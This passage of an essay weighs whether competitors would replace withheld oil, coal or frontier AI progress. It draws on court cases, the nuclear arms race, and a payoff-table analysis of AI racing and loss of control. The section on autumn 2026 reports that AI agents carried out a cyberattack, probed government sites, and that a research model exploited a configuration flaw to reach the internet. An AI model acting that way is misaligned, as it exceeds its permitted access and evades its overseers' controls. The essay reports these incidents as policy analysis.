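*Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2014) uses a more detailed model to study Norway. The model includes coal and gas as well as oil, counts emissions from extraction, and treats OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, as a single large producer that adjusts its output to maximise its income. If Norway leaves oil in the ground that would release 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide when burned, extra oil from other countries adds back about 55 tonnes, and consumers who switch to coal and gas add another 9. Norway avoids 3 tonnes by not extracting the oil, while foreign producers emit 4 more extracting theirs. Overall, emissions fall by 35 tonnes, or by 38 if OPEC is modelled as an ordinary competitor.

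So roughly a third of the apparent benefit remains, much less than a campaigner might claim by counting only the Norwegian oil. It was still enough to change the policy advice. Fæhn and colleagues calculated that the cheapest way for Norway to cut global emissions by 5 million tonnes was to get about two thirds of the cut from producing less oil and the rest from consuming less. A minister later called the strategy "a complete dead end", according to Science Norway, because Norway would lose jobs and oil revenue for very small reductions in emissions. Most of her complaint is about who would bear these losses, and it could be reasonable even if no other producer replaced any of the oil.

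### Would the replacement be dirtier?

Albanese's claim also depends on how polluting the replacement is. If other sellers replace 56 percent of the withheld fuel, withholding it raises emissions only if the replacement is more than about 1.8 times as polluting (1 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.8).

The differences between kinds of oil are much smaller than that, since most of the emissions come from burning the oil. Prest and colleagues put average life-cycle emissions at 480 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per barrel for European oil and 650 for the Canadian oil sands. If oil sands supplied all the replacement for a withheld European barrel, they would add back 0.56 × 650 = 364 kilograms, so emissions would still fall by 116. Withholding a barrel from the oil sands saves more, about 350 kilograms if average oil replaces it and 280 if other oil sands do. Net emissions fell in nearly 99 percent of 1.53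 million simulations with varying elasticities and kinds of oil.

Gas gives producers a better case. Offshore Norge (2021), the Norwegian industry's association, says that producing and delivering Russian pipeline gas causes four times the emissions of Norwegian gas, and American gas shipped as a liquid almost nine times. These ratios leave out burning the gas, which releases about the same amount wherever it comes from, so the overall difference is far smaller than ninefold. But buyers who lose gas may also turn to coal, which emits more. Because of this, Fæhn and colleagues could not tell whether producing less gas would lower or raise global emissions, so they left it out of their proposed cuts. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, however, estimates in *The Norwegian emissions dilemma* that approving no new Norwegian oil and gas projects would add 230 million tonnes of emissions between 2024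 and 2040.

The argument that a worse rival would supply the fuel instead is therefore weak for oil and unresolved for gas, and a country that exports both cannot use its record on gas to defend its oil exports.

### Full replacement in court

Judges have considered the claim that other suppliers would replace everything one seller withheld. In Wyoming's Powder River Basin, the US Bureau of Land Management approved four leases containing about two billion tons of coal. Burning that coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or roughly 6 percent of American emissions in 2008. The bureau reasoned that refusing the leases would not change national emissions, because demand for electricity was growing and other mines could supply the same amount of coal.

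In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit called this assumption unsupported and irrational. The bureau had no evidence that other mines could easily replace 230 million tons a year at a comparable price. It had written that the replacement coal would cost more but had not considered whether power companies would then buy less. A government forecast that the bureau relied on projected that coal use in 2030 would be 16 percent lower if coal cost 52 percent more. That is about 0.3 percent less coal for each 1 percent increase in price, close to the average response that Prest and colleagues found for oil.

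The environmental groups won the argument but did not stop the mining. The court told the bureau to redo its analysis but let the leases stand, and mining had already begun under three of them. The law required the bureau to account honestly for the consequences, but still allowed it to choose the more harmful option.

In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales stopped the proposed Rocky Hill coal mine. The company's climate expert had testified that if Australia did not meet the demand for coking coal, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case* quotes Chief Justice Brian Preston's reply that there was "no certainty" of this and that the argument was "flawed". In effect he asked the company to prove that another mine would replace its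 own, as Christensen would ask of an arms seller. But *New decision rejects long-standing arguments concerning greenhouse gas emissions* (2019), by the law firm Clayton Utz, notes that he refused the mine mainly on grounds other than climate, so a better argument about replacement might not have saved it.

Britain's Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that Surrey County Council should have assessed the emissions from burning Horse Hill's oil before allowing its production. In *R (on the application of Sarah Finch) v Surrey County Council*, the court drew on a UN report to state that leaving oil in the ground "does not result in a corresponding increase in production elsewhere". It gave no figure for Horse Hill. The statement rules out full replacement, but other producers could still replace 50 or even 80 percent of the oil. The majority also rejected the idea that the emissions were outside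 the operators' control, because the operators could choose not to extract the oil, as Cornerstone Barristers' *Finch vs Surrey County Council judgment handed down* explains. In January 2025 Scotland's Court of Session followed the ruling and found the consents for the Rosebank oil field and the Jackdaw gas field unlawful because nobody had assessed the emissions from burning their fuel.

Producers have done better in other Australian cases. Queensland's Land Court accepted that power stations would burn as much coal with or without the Alpha mine, because they could buy it elsewhere. A community group challenged the mine's approval and lost in the state's Supreme Court in 2015 and again on appeal. Environmental Law Australia reports that the High Court declined to hear the case in 2017, saying only that it was not a suitable case for deciding the questions raised. The higher courts were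 reviewing whether the Land Court's decision was lawful, so they could uphold it without agreeing that other coal would replace Alpha's.

Tanya Plibersek, then the federal environment minister, also won when a Queensland environmental group took her to court over two coal mine extensions because she had not considered the emissions from burning the coal. *Coal mine climate change case* (Pam, 2024) relays an ABC report that she relied on the drug dealer's defence and a "drop in the ocean" argument, that the mines' emissions were too small to matter. The first argument denies that stopping the mines would reduce emissions, while the second concedes a reduction but calls it negligible. The Federal Court dismissed the case in October 2023, and the full court dismissed the appeal in May 2024. Here too the judges were deciding whether the minister had applied the statute lawfully. The Conversation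 suggests she could have made a more candid argument, that Australians were unwilling to bear the short-run costs of giving up coal.

### What made replacement higher or lower

Other sellers usually replaced only part of what one seller withheld. For oil, the central estimates range from about 40 to 57 percent. Replacement is closest to complete when rivals can supply the same product at the same cost, as with street drugs and probably tear gas. When each additional supplier has higher costs than the last, the price rises and some buyers stop buying.

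How many buyers drop out depends on what else they can use. Electric cars give drivers an alternative to petrol, which lowers the replacement rate for oil. But they may also reduce demand so far that many oil producers have spare capacity, which would raise the rate. Prest and colleagues do not claim to know which effect will be larger. Replacement also depends on whether rivals can expand. The American shale boom made oil supply more responsive to price. Most large banks and insurers now refuse to back new coal projects, so a closed mine is harder to replace than its competitors' reserves would suggest. In the first few months, neither drillers nor drivers can change much, and estimates of the elasticities of supply and demand are often close to zero.

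Over many decades, the answer depends on whether the withheld fuel stays in the ground. In a model that the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1931, the owners of a limited resource choose when to sell it but eventually sell it all. If other producers will sell all their reserves anyway, a higher price only makes them sell sooner. Each barrel that one country locks away forever then reduces the total the world burns by a full barrel, so the long-run replacement rate is zero. But a later government may reopen the field. *Carbon Leakage*, a study of the medium and long term, also starts from the gradual depletion of fuel but finds rates approaching 100 percent, because the world eventually uses most of what one country saved unless a political or technological breakthrough comes early enough to leave some carbon underground for good. Prest and colleagues reject Hotelling's model because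 the evidence for it is weak, and expect cheap alternatives to leave some reserves unsold. Even if somebody eventually burns the saved fuel, the delay has some value because it postpones the damage and allows more time for a breakthrough.

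## If one AI company stopped, how soon would others fill the gap?

Other producers replace roughly half of the oil that one country withholds, but nobody has a comparable figure for frontier AI. An AI company that stops mainly withholds progress, meaning a better model than any that exists today, so the replacement rate is easier to measure in months. Suppose a company stops for two years, and the best model in the world is then three months less advanced than it would have been. Others have supplied 21 of the 24 months of progress, a replacement rate of 88 percent. To estimate the rate for a real company, we need to know who else is near the frontier and how far behind they are.

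### Who is at the frontier

In late 2026 four American companies are at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Meta is trying to join them. Rankings soon go out of date because the companies change places on the leaderboards every month, according to *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026). Amodei says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

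Besides the United States, only China has well-funded companies trying to reach the AI frontier, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that urges the United States to keep its lead. The paper mentions 13 top Chinese developers, of which the best known include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

The Chinese companies have much less money to spend. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend 650 billion dollars in one year. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend a little over 53 billion over three years. That is about 18 billion a year, compared with an average of more than 160 billion for each of the four American companies.

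Much of the money goes on computing power, or compute. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which shows roughly how much power the computers can draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips filled the buildings. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as the Huawei site.

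Two data centres are a narrow basis for comparing two countries, and Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that may match or slightly exceed Horinger. But Huawei's total sales also suggest a large gap. By the end of March 2026, the company had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, each about 76 percent as powerful as an H100. Together they would equal about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60 percent of Colossus 2 alone. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

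Chinese companies have also used smuggled Nvidia chips and rented others in data centres just outside China. The American government and AI companies moved to close off both sources in November 2026, according to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026).

Frontier AI has far fewer suppliers than oil, but if one of the leading American companies stopped, three others would be only a few months from matching it.

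### How far behind the followers are

Chinese language models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI figures that TIME reported. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the gap at several months or more, and suggested that tighter controls on chips and on copying could widen it to between 12 and 24 months. By late November, Parekh said the lead had grown to nine months, from between three and six. These estimates are rough, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its Chinese competitors, but no estimate here puts the present lead at much more than nine months.

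Followers can copy a particular advance faster than average. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model with the same ability. R1 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it.

The strongest open-weight models now come from China, so they are at least as far behind the American frontier as China's best models are. The gap may widen, because Chinese companies seem to be moving towards keeping their best models to themselves, according to Anthropic.

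### How a capability spreads

Companies can get ideas from a leader's published research. In 2017 Google's researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. A company that reads such a paper still has to gather data, buy compute and find out by trial and error what works. Sometimes competitors can learn enough from the leader's product without a paper. OpenAI kept quiet about how it made o1, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the release showed competitors that the approach worked at scale. They could then spend heavily on it with much less risk of failure.

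Employees who change jobs take knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon worked at both companies. A researcher can keep every document confidential and still save a new employer months of work by knowing what isn't worth trying.

A follower can also train on a rival's outputs, which engineers call distillation. It opens accounts with the leader's service, sends a very large number of questions, and trains its own model to give similar answers. This spares the follower from having to discover, as the leader did, how to make a model answer well. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A leader can prevent distillation of its best model by not releasing it, but then it forgoes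 the revenue from selling access.

When a company releases a model's weights, competitors can run and adapt the model, but they can't learn from the weights how to train a better one. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out DeepSeek's methods.

Theft could be the fastest way for others to fill the gap, because a spy could copy a model's parameters on the day its owner finishes training it. Arbel and Tokson consider AI companies' data centres easier targets than the government facilities that hold nuclear secrets, and say there has been at least one known theft of proprietary data from a major AI company. The risk of theft is one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying its next model.

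None of these channels supplies chips. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technologies spread very slowly. A few countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these depend on huge investment and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different, and that o1 moved the competition away from compute and towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate. Anthropic disagrees, arguing that discovering better algorithms takes many experiments, each of which needs compute.

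Both views may be partly right, because copying a method usually takes much less compute than discovering it. A country with a small fraction of America's chips might stay seven months behind for years, yet be unable to advance as fast on its own.

### Nuclear weapons spread more slowly

The Soviet Union took much longer to match American nuclear weapons than DeepSeek took to match o1.

| Capability | First to reach it | Follower | Interval |
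|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Two-stage thermonuclear bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Reasoning model | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Frontier language models, on average | American companies | Chinese companies | 7 months |

How long the Soviet Union took to match the American hydrogen bomb depends on what counts as a match. In August 1953, nine months after the first American thermonuclear test, it exploded a simpler bomb that got part of its energy from fusion.

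The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and secrecy doesn't explain the delay very well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed its plutonium bomb design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. But Soviet engineers still needed uranium, reactors and plants for extracting plutonium. The nearest equivalent in AI is chips, which are a smaller obstacle to a thief because running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training it did.

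The number of nuclear states also grew more slowly than people had feared. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Some countries with the skill to build a bomb, such as Sweden and West Germany, never did, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them.

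So an actor that could fill a gap doesn't always do so. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly reassuring about AI. A government that gives up nuclear weapons saves money and may still have a nuclear ally to protect it, while a company that gives up a better model loses customers to its rivals.

### Two readings of a short lag

When competitors are only months behind the leading AI company, the effect of its stopping depends on why they are so close. If they can make the same advances on their own, they will soon do whatever the leader refuses to do, which supports the no-difference version of the competitor argument. If they are close because they copy the leader, stopping also leaves them with less to copy, and racing gives the leader only a brief advantage. Arbel and Tokson take this second view. They argue that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China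 will have something comparable, and that the same holds in reverse.

Amodei (2026) partly agrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still defends the "race to the top" but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to superintelligence to set a good example leads others to race there too. If they are right that the leader accelerates the field, the spur is larger and the replacement rate is lower, because followers would be slower without the leader.

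How soon rivals would fill the gap depends on how fast they would progress with nobody ahead of them. The table shows what share of the lost progress they would make up under invented but plausible assumptions.

| Who stops | 6 weeks | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, level with its closest rival | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One company, 3 months ahead of its closest rival | 0% | 75% | 88% |
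| All American companies, 9 months ahead of China, which continues at full speed | 0% | 25% | 63% |
| The same, but China slows to half speed once it has nothing left to copy | 0% | 13% | 31% |

In the last row, every American company stops for two years. Chinese companies would spend nine months catching up with what the Americans had already done. In the other 15 months, working at half speed, they would add seven and a half months of new progress. Without the stop, the frontier would have moved 24 months, so the Chinese companies would have replaced 31 percent of that progress.

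If a single American company stops for good, the first reading is close to the truth. The other three have the compute to continue at nearly full speed and can still learn from one another. They might even speed up, because an AI company that closes frees chips and researchers that its rivals badly want, whereas no other producer can pump the oil that Norway leaves in the ground. A company that stops advancing and keeps its chips and staff for safety research doesn't give its rivals that help. It would still lose customers quickly, since many people treat the leading models as interchangeable and switch for a better price.

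The second reading is stronger when applied to all the American companies together. Because Chinese companies have so much less compute, they would probably slow down if they had no American models to copy. Nobody knows by how much, so half speed is only a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. Even so, the replacement rate for the whole American industry is almost certainly much lower than the rate for any one company in it. A chief executive who points out that three American competitors would carry on has a good reason not to expect much from stopping alone, but that doesn't show it would be useless for all four to stop.

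Even a low replacement rate may not leave enough time to reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he expects an international agreement would be necessary.

Critics also say that an AI freeze could strengthen the largest companies just as others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). That could happen if a rule held every company back. If only the leaders held back, however, the smaller companies would gain on them, which is what the leaders say they fear.

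### The restraint of autumn 2026

Two frontier companies held back in the second half of 2026, though for much less than a year. OpenAI paused development in July after its AI agents carried out a cyberattack on the startup Hugging Face, and said in August that it was deliberately slowing down.

Observers disagreed about whether OpenAI's rivals were also slowing down. On 19 August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote that the whole frontier seemed almost to have paused. He compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, but noted that the companies had made no formal agreement. The same day, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasted OpenAI with Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was arguing that the real danger was a few companies controlling AI.

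OpenAI paused again on 25 September. It stopped training its most capable models because a research model had exploited a mistake in the system's configuration and gained limited access to the internet. While it strengthened its defences, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

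OpenAI lost six days of training during the pause. Its customers had little reason to leave, because it released another new model four days in (Le Recul, *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau*, 2026). President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Rivals could hardly have done much in six days that they weren't already doing, so the pause is weak evidence about what would happen if a company stopped for longer.

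Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It had planned to begin pretraining its next generation of models that month. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic postponed the start until January, at least six weeks later, to improve the models' alignment and protect their parameters from theft. No accident forced the delay, and Anthropic said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

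Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and if a company is three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. The delay was only part of what Anthropic gave up. Constantin reports that some launches slipped because the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better defences against misuse. In recent months it had also moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 others were following, including some of its most senior staff.

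Anthropic's rivals have kept working. On 29 November, the day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to AI that helps to improve itself. Google's progress affects how much the delay can achieve. If Anthropic is three months ahead, no rival will fill the six-week gap. If Google has drawn level, it will advance the frontier without Anthropic, and the replacement rate could be close to 100 percent. Only Anthropic's and Google's staff know how their unreleased models compare, and in early December it is too soon to tell whether Anthropic has fallen behind because of the delay.

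Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. This is meant to slow the process in which each model helps build the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model of AI development. In it, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delay is longer than the wait because the developer waits again after each new model. It is still small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

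The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Anthropic's promised 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to become extremely capable. Six waits would then delay that outcome by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. The effect would be smaller if Anthropic waited while an equally advanced rival did not. Amodei has called the 14 days an experiment and a first small step, and he wants Congress to impose a speed limit on the whole industry.

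OpenAI stopped twice and remained one of the leaders, which suggests that a frontier company can pause in at least some cases. These episodes cannot show how much rivals would replace over the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

### Replacing an employee

An employee who says "someone else will do it" usually means that the company would fill the vacancy, which is often true. Frontier companies pay well and attract many applicants (Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people). When an employee leaves, the company loses the difference between their work and their replacement's. If an engineer is 10 percent more productive than the replacement, the company loses a tenth of one engineer's output, plus whatever it loses while the post is empty.

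The difference can be much larger for a senior researcher who knows things that few other people know. Anthropic evidently thinks such people matter, since it announced moving several of them to safety work as a way of slowing down. The difference also grows when many people leave at once, because the company has to hire from further down its list of applicants, much as oil buyers have to turn to more expensive wells.

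The effect of quitting also depends on where the employee goes. Someone who leaves to do the same work for a rival withholds nothing from the industry and may help the rival catch up, but moving to alignment research or leaving frontier AI altogether does deprive the industry of some of that work.

The replacement rate for an employee is a poor guide to the rate for the company. Anthropic could fill almost any single vacancy, but that doesn't show whether Google or DeepSeek could make up for the loss of Anthropic. An employee who argues that China would build the technology anyway is making a claim about a whole national industry. The evidence for that claim would have to be about China's access to chips and how far behind it is, not the number of job applicants.

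People who turn down a job may change how a company behaves even if it hires someone else, provided they explain their reasons. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source, and these candidates were joining a frontier company rather than refusing to work for one.

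## Is winning the AI race worth more than winning earlier races?

If an oil exporter such as Norway left its oil in the ground, it would lose jobs and revenue, but whichever country sold the oil instead would not gain power over it. A state that comes second in a race for a decisive weapon may lose its independence, and with it any chance to recover. The unacceptable-loss version of the competitor argument is therefore most persuasive in matters of war. Americans relied on it twice in the 1940s, and historians now know a good deal about what America's rivals were doing then.

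### The German bomb

Allied physicists had good reason to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The experiments that revealed nuclear fission took place in Germany in December 1938, according to The New York Review of Books. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb, because he wanted the Allies to be able to deter Hitler from using one.

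Germany was far behind in the race for the atomic bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1994), British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They seem to have made no great effort to alert their American colleagues, who did not accept what they were told. Leading German nuclear scientists also misjudged the race. According to Bernstein and Cassidy, they still believed they were ahead when they heard about Hiroshima, by which time they were prisoners.

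Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. He says in Underwood (2009), *Joseph Rotblat*, that it had done so long before. He resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Rotblat Account* he recalls that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had already remarked over dinner in March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat also says that other scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany stayed on, most often because they were curious whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

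Fear of Germany was a strong justification for starting the Manhattan Project, because the fear was reasonable at first and losing to Hitler would have been about as bad as a loss can be. Competition could not justify continuing after Germany dropped out of the race, since it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, according to CERN Courier. Ending the war sooner may have been a good reason to continue, but it had nothing to do with a competitor.

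### The hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, US officials began to debate whether to build a hydrogen bomb, or "super", which would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and would be hundreds of times as powerful. In October the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build it. Six of the eight who signed wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, proposed inviting other nations to join in a pledge not to develop it.

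In reply to the argument that the Russians might build a hydrogen bomb, the six wrote that an American programme would not deter them. If the Soviet Union ever used one, they argued, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return, so the United States could survive coming second.

Senator Brien McMahon thought losing the race to build the hydrogen bomb, or "super", would be fatal. In *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, he accused opponents of the bomb of inconsistency. If the super could do no more than existing bombs, they had no special reason to object to it, and if it was a new order of weapon, it would surely be decisive. An attacker could destroy the enemy's largest industrial areas with half a dozen supers, then use the hundreds of atomic bombs this saved against air and sea bases, leaving the enemy little to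 retaliate with. McMahon wrote that if the Soviet Union got the super first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain", but that America had a chance of avoiding it by getting the super first.

Truman had already decided to go ahead with work on the hydrogen bomb before his seven-minute meeting with his three advisers on 31 January 1950. He asked them, "What the hell are we waiting for?", according to an account published by Oxford University Press.

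McMahon was right that Soviet scientists were already at work. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* shows from Soviet records that the government ordered research on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, more than a year and a half before Truman's decision. But American research had prompted the order. That March, the spy Klaus Fuchs had handed over documents about it, which Soviet leaders took as proof of an intensive American effort, according to *The Riddle of the Third Idea* in Scientific American. They were mistaken, since by McMahon's own account the American programme then aimed to have a hydrogen bomb by about 1958.

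The Americans then committed themselves to a design that could not work. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history that physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. Within months of Truman's decision, new calculations showed that the bomb would need enormous amounts of tritium, which reactors could make only by making less plutonium for other bombs. Even with that much tritium, the fusion reaction would probably die out. Bethe thought scientists could have done these calculations before the decision. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, through what Bethe called a series of accidents.

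In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York considered what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He thought the first Soviet superbomb would most probably have come in 1957 or 1958 instead of 1955, because Soviet scientists would have lacked the stimulus of an American test and the clues in its fallout. In the worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested theirs in 1955, and the United States, alarmed by the smaller Soviet test of 1953, would have tested its own at about the same time or a few months later. That gap would hardly have mattered, because building a stockpile takes years after the first test, and America's atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime.

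The delay York expected is uncertain. Fuchs's documents had already described radiation implosion, the principle behind the successful design, although Soviet physicists seem not to have seen its importance until 1954. The pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed might well have failed too. Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later dismissed the idea, according to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990). But York's case for waiting doesn't depend on Soviet restraint. If he is right, McMahon correctly predicted what the Soviets would do but greatly overestimated the harm of coming second.

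### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing for such an advantage but explains how AI is supposed to provide it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. A country that alone controlled AGI could automate most work, including research. It would pull ahead in wealth and technology, and could use both to gain military superiority. Progress would be even faster if each generation of AI quickly built a better one, which the paper calls an intelligence explosion.

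Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". That year, Amodei proposed that a group of democracies build powerful AI quickly while denying chips to their rivals. Authoritarian countries would then have to either become democratic in exchange for a share of the benefits or face a superior army.

In its 2028 paper, Anthropic argues that AI may free authoritarian governments from needing large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, a need that has limited how far they could go. Anthropic also expects new capabilities to change the military balance quickly, since a government could deploy them within weeks. It gives the example of its own model, Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first,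 China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. The lead would also tend to grow, because the side with more chips would discover better algorithms too.

Yet Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic expects a continuing contest, in which China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster. Falling behind in such a contest would be serious, but much less so than being dominated, and the loser might recover some ground.

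Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, that most technologies have spread without letting the leading country dominate the rest. Edison got rich from electricity, and Benz and Ford from cars, but their countries didn't rule the others, and every developed country now has both technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies merely had slightly worse planes. Alexander thinks AI is like the stealth bomber unless it begins to improve itself so fast that a small lead becomes an enormous one.

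A short lead could matter a great deal if AI research sped up. China's best models are at most about nine months behind America's. If research became ten times faster, the leader would make as much progress in those nine months as it would in seven and a half years at the old pace. That possibility is less remote than it was when Alexander wrote, during Joe Biden's presidency, because Google DeepMind now credits a leap in its models to AI that helps to improve itself.

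Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even an intelligence explosion would let one country dominate. The leader might have to be many steps ahead, and its rivals would try to stop it. They could sabotage or bomb its data centres, or steal its model, since AI companies cannot yet keep out the most capable state hackers. Military strength may also depend on having many drones and other weapons, which take time to manufacture.

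The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues have proposed that countries deter any bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. If this worked, a country could decline to race without putting itself at the winner's mercy, much as York thought America's atomic bombs would have protected it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether to recommend this form of deterrence. A government might fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a superintelligence there, and the threat would weaken as better algorithms made large data centres less necessary.

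An intelligence explosion is the most plausible way to gain a decisive advantage, but it is also the situation in which a human winner is least likely to keep that advantage. People would have very little time to correct one system before it built a far more capable one, so the leader would be more likely to lose control of its AI.

### When the winner may lose control

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to show how supporters of racing see the contest. The first figure in each cell is the outcome's value to us, and the second is its value to the rival. They chose the figures only to rank the outcomes.

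| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 / 3 | 0 / 4 |
| We race | 4 / 0 | 2 / 2 |

Racing gives us 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Racing is best whatever the rival does, so both sides race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

These figures hold only if the winner stays in control of the AI it builds. Suppose instead that whenever anyone races, there is a 50 percent chance of losing control of the AI, and that this outcome is worth 0 to either side, the same as losing to the rival. A side that races alone can then expect 2 instead of 4. If both race, each can expect 1 instead of 2.

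| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 / 3 | 0 / 2 |
| We race | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

Racing is still the better reply to a rival who races. But if the rival holds back, we now get 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they don't trust one another. With these figures, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more likely than not to do the same. The chance of losing control doesn't have to be as high as 50 percent, because racing alone is worth less than 3 once that chance passes 25 percent.

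Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same ranking by a different argument. They lower the value of racing because it is dangerous and because the winner might not dominate anyone. They also raise the value of joint restraint, since countries that cooperate could share safety research and help each other prevent misuse. The ranking depends on this increase, because without it their figures for racing alone and for joint restraint are equal.

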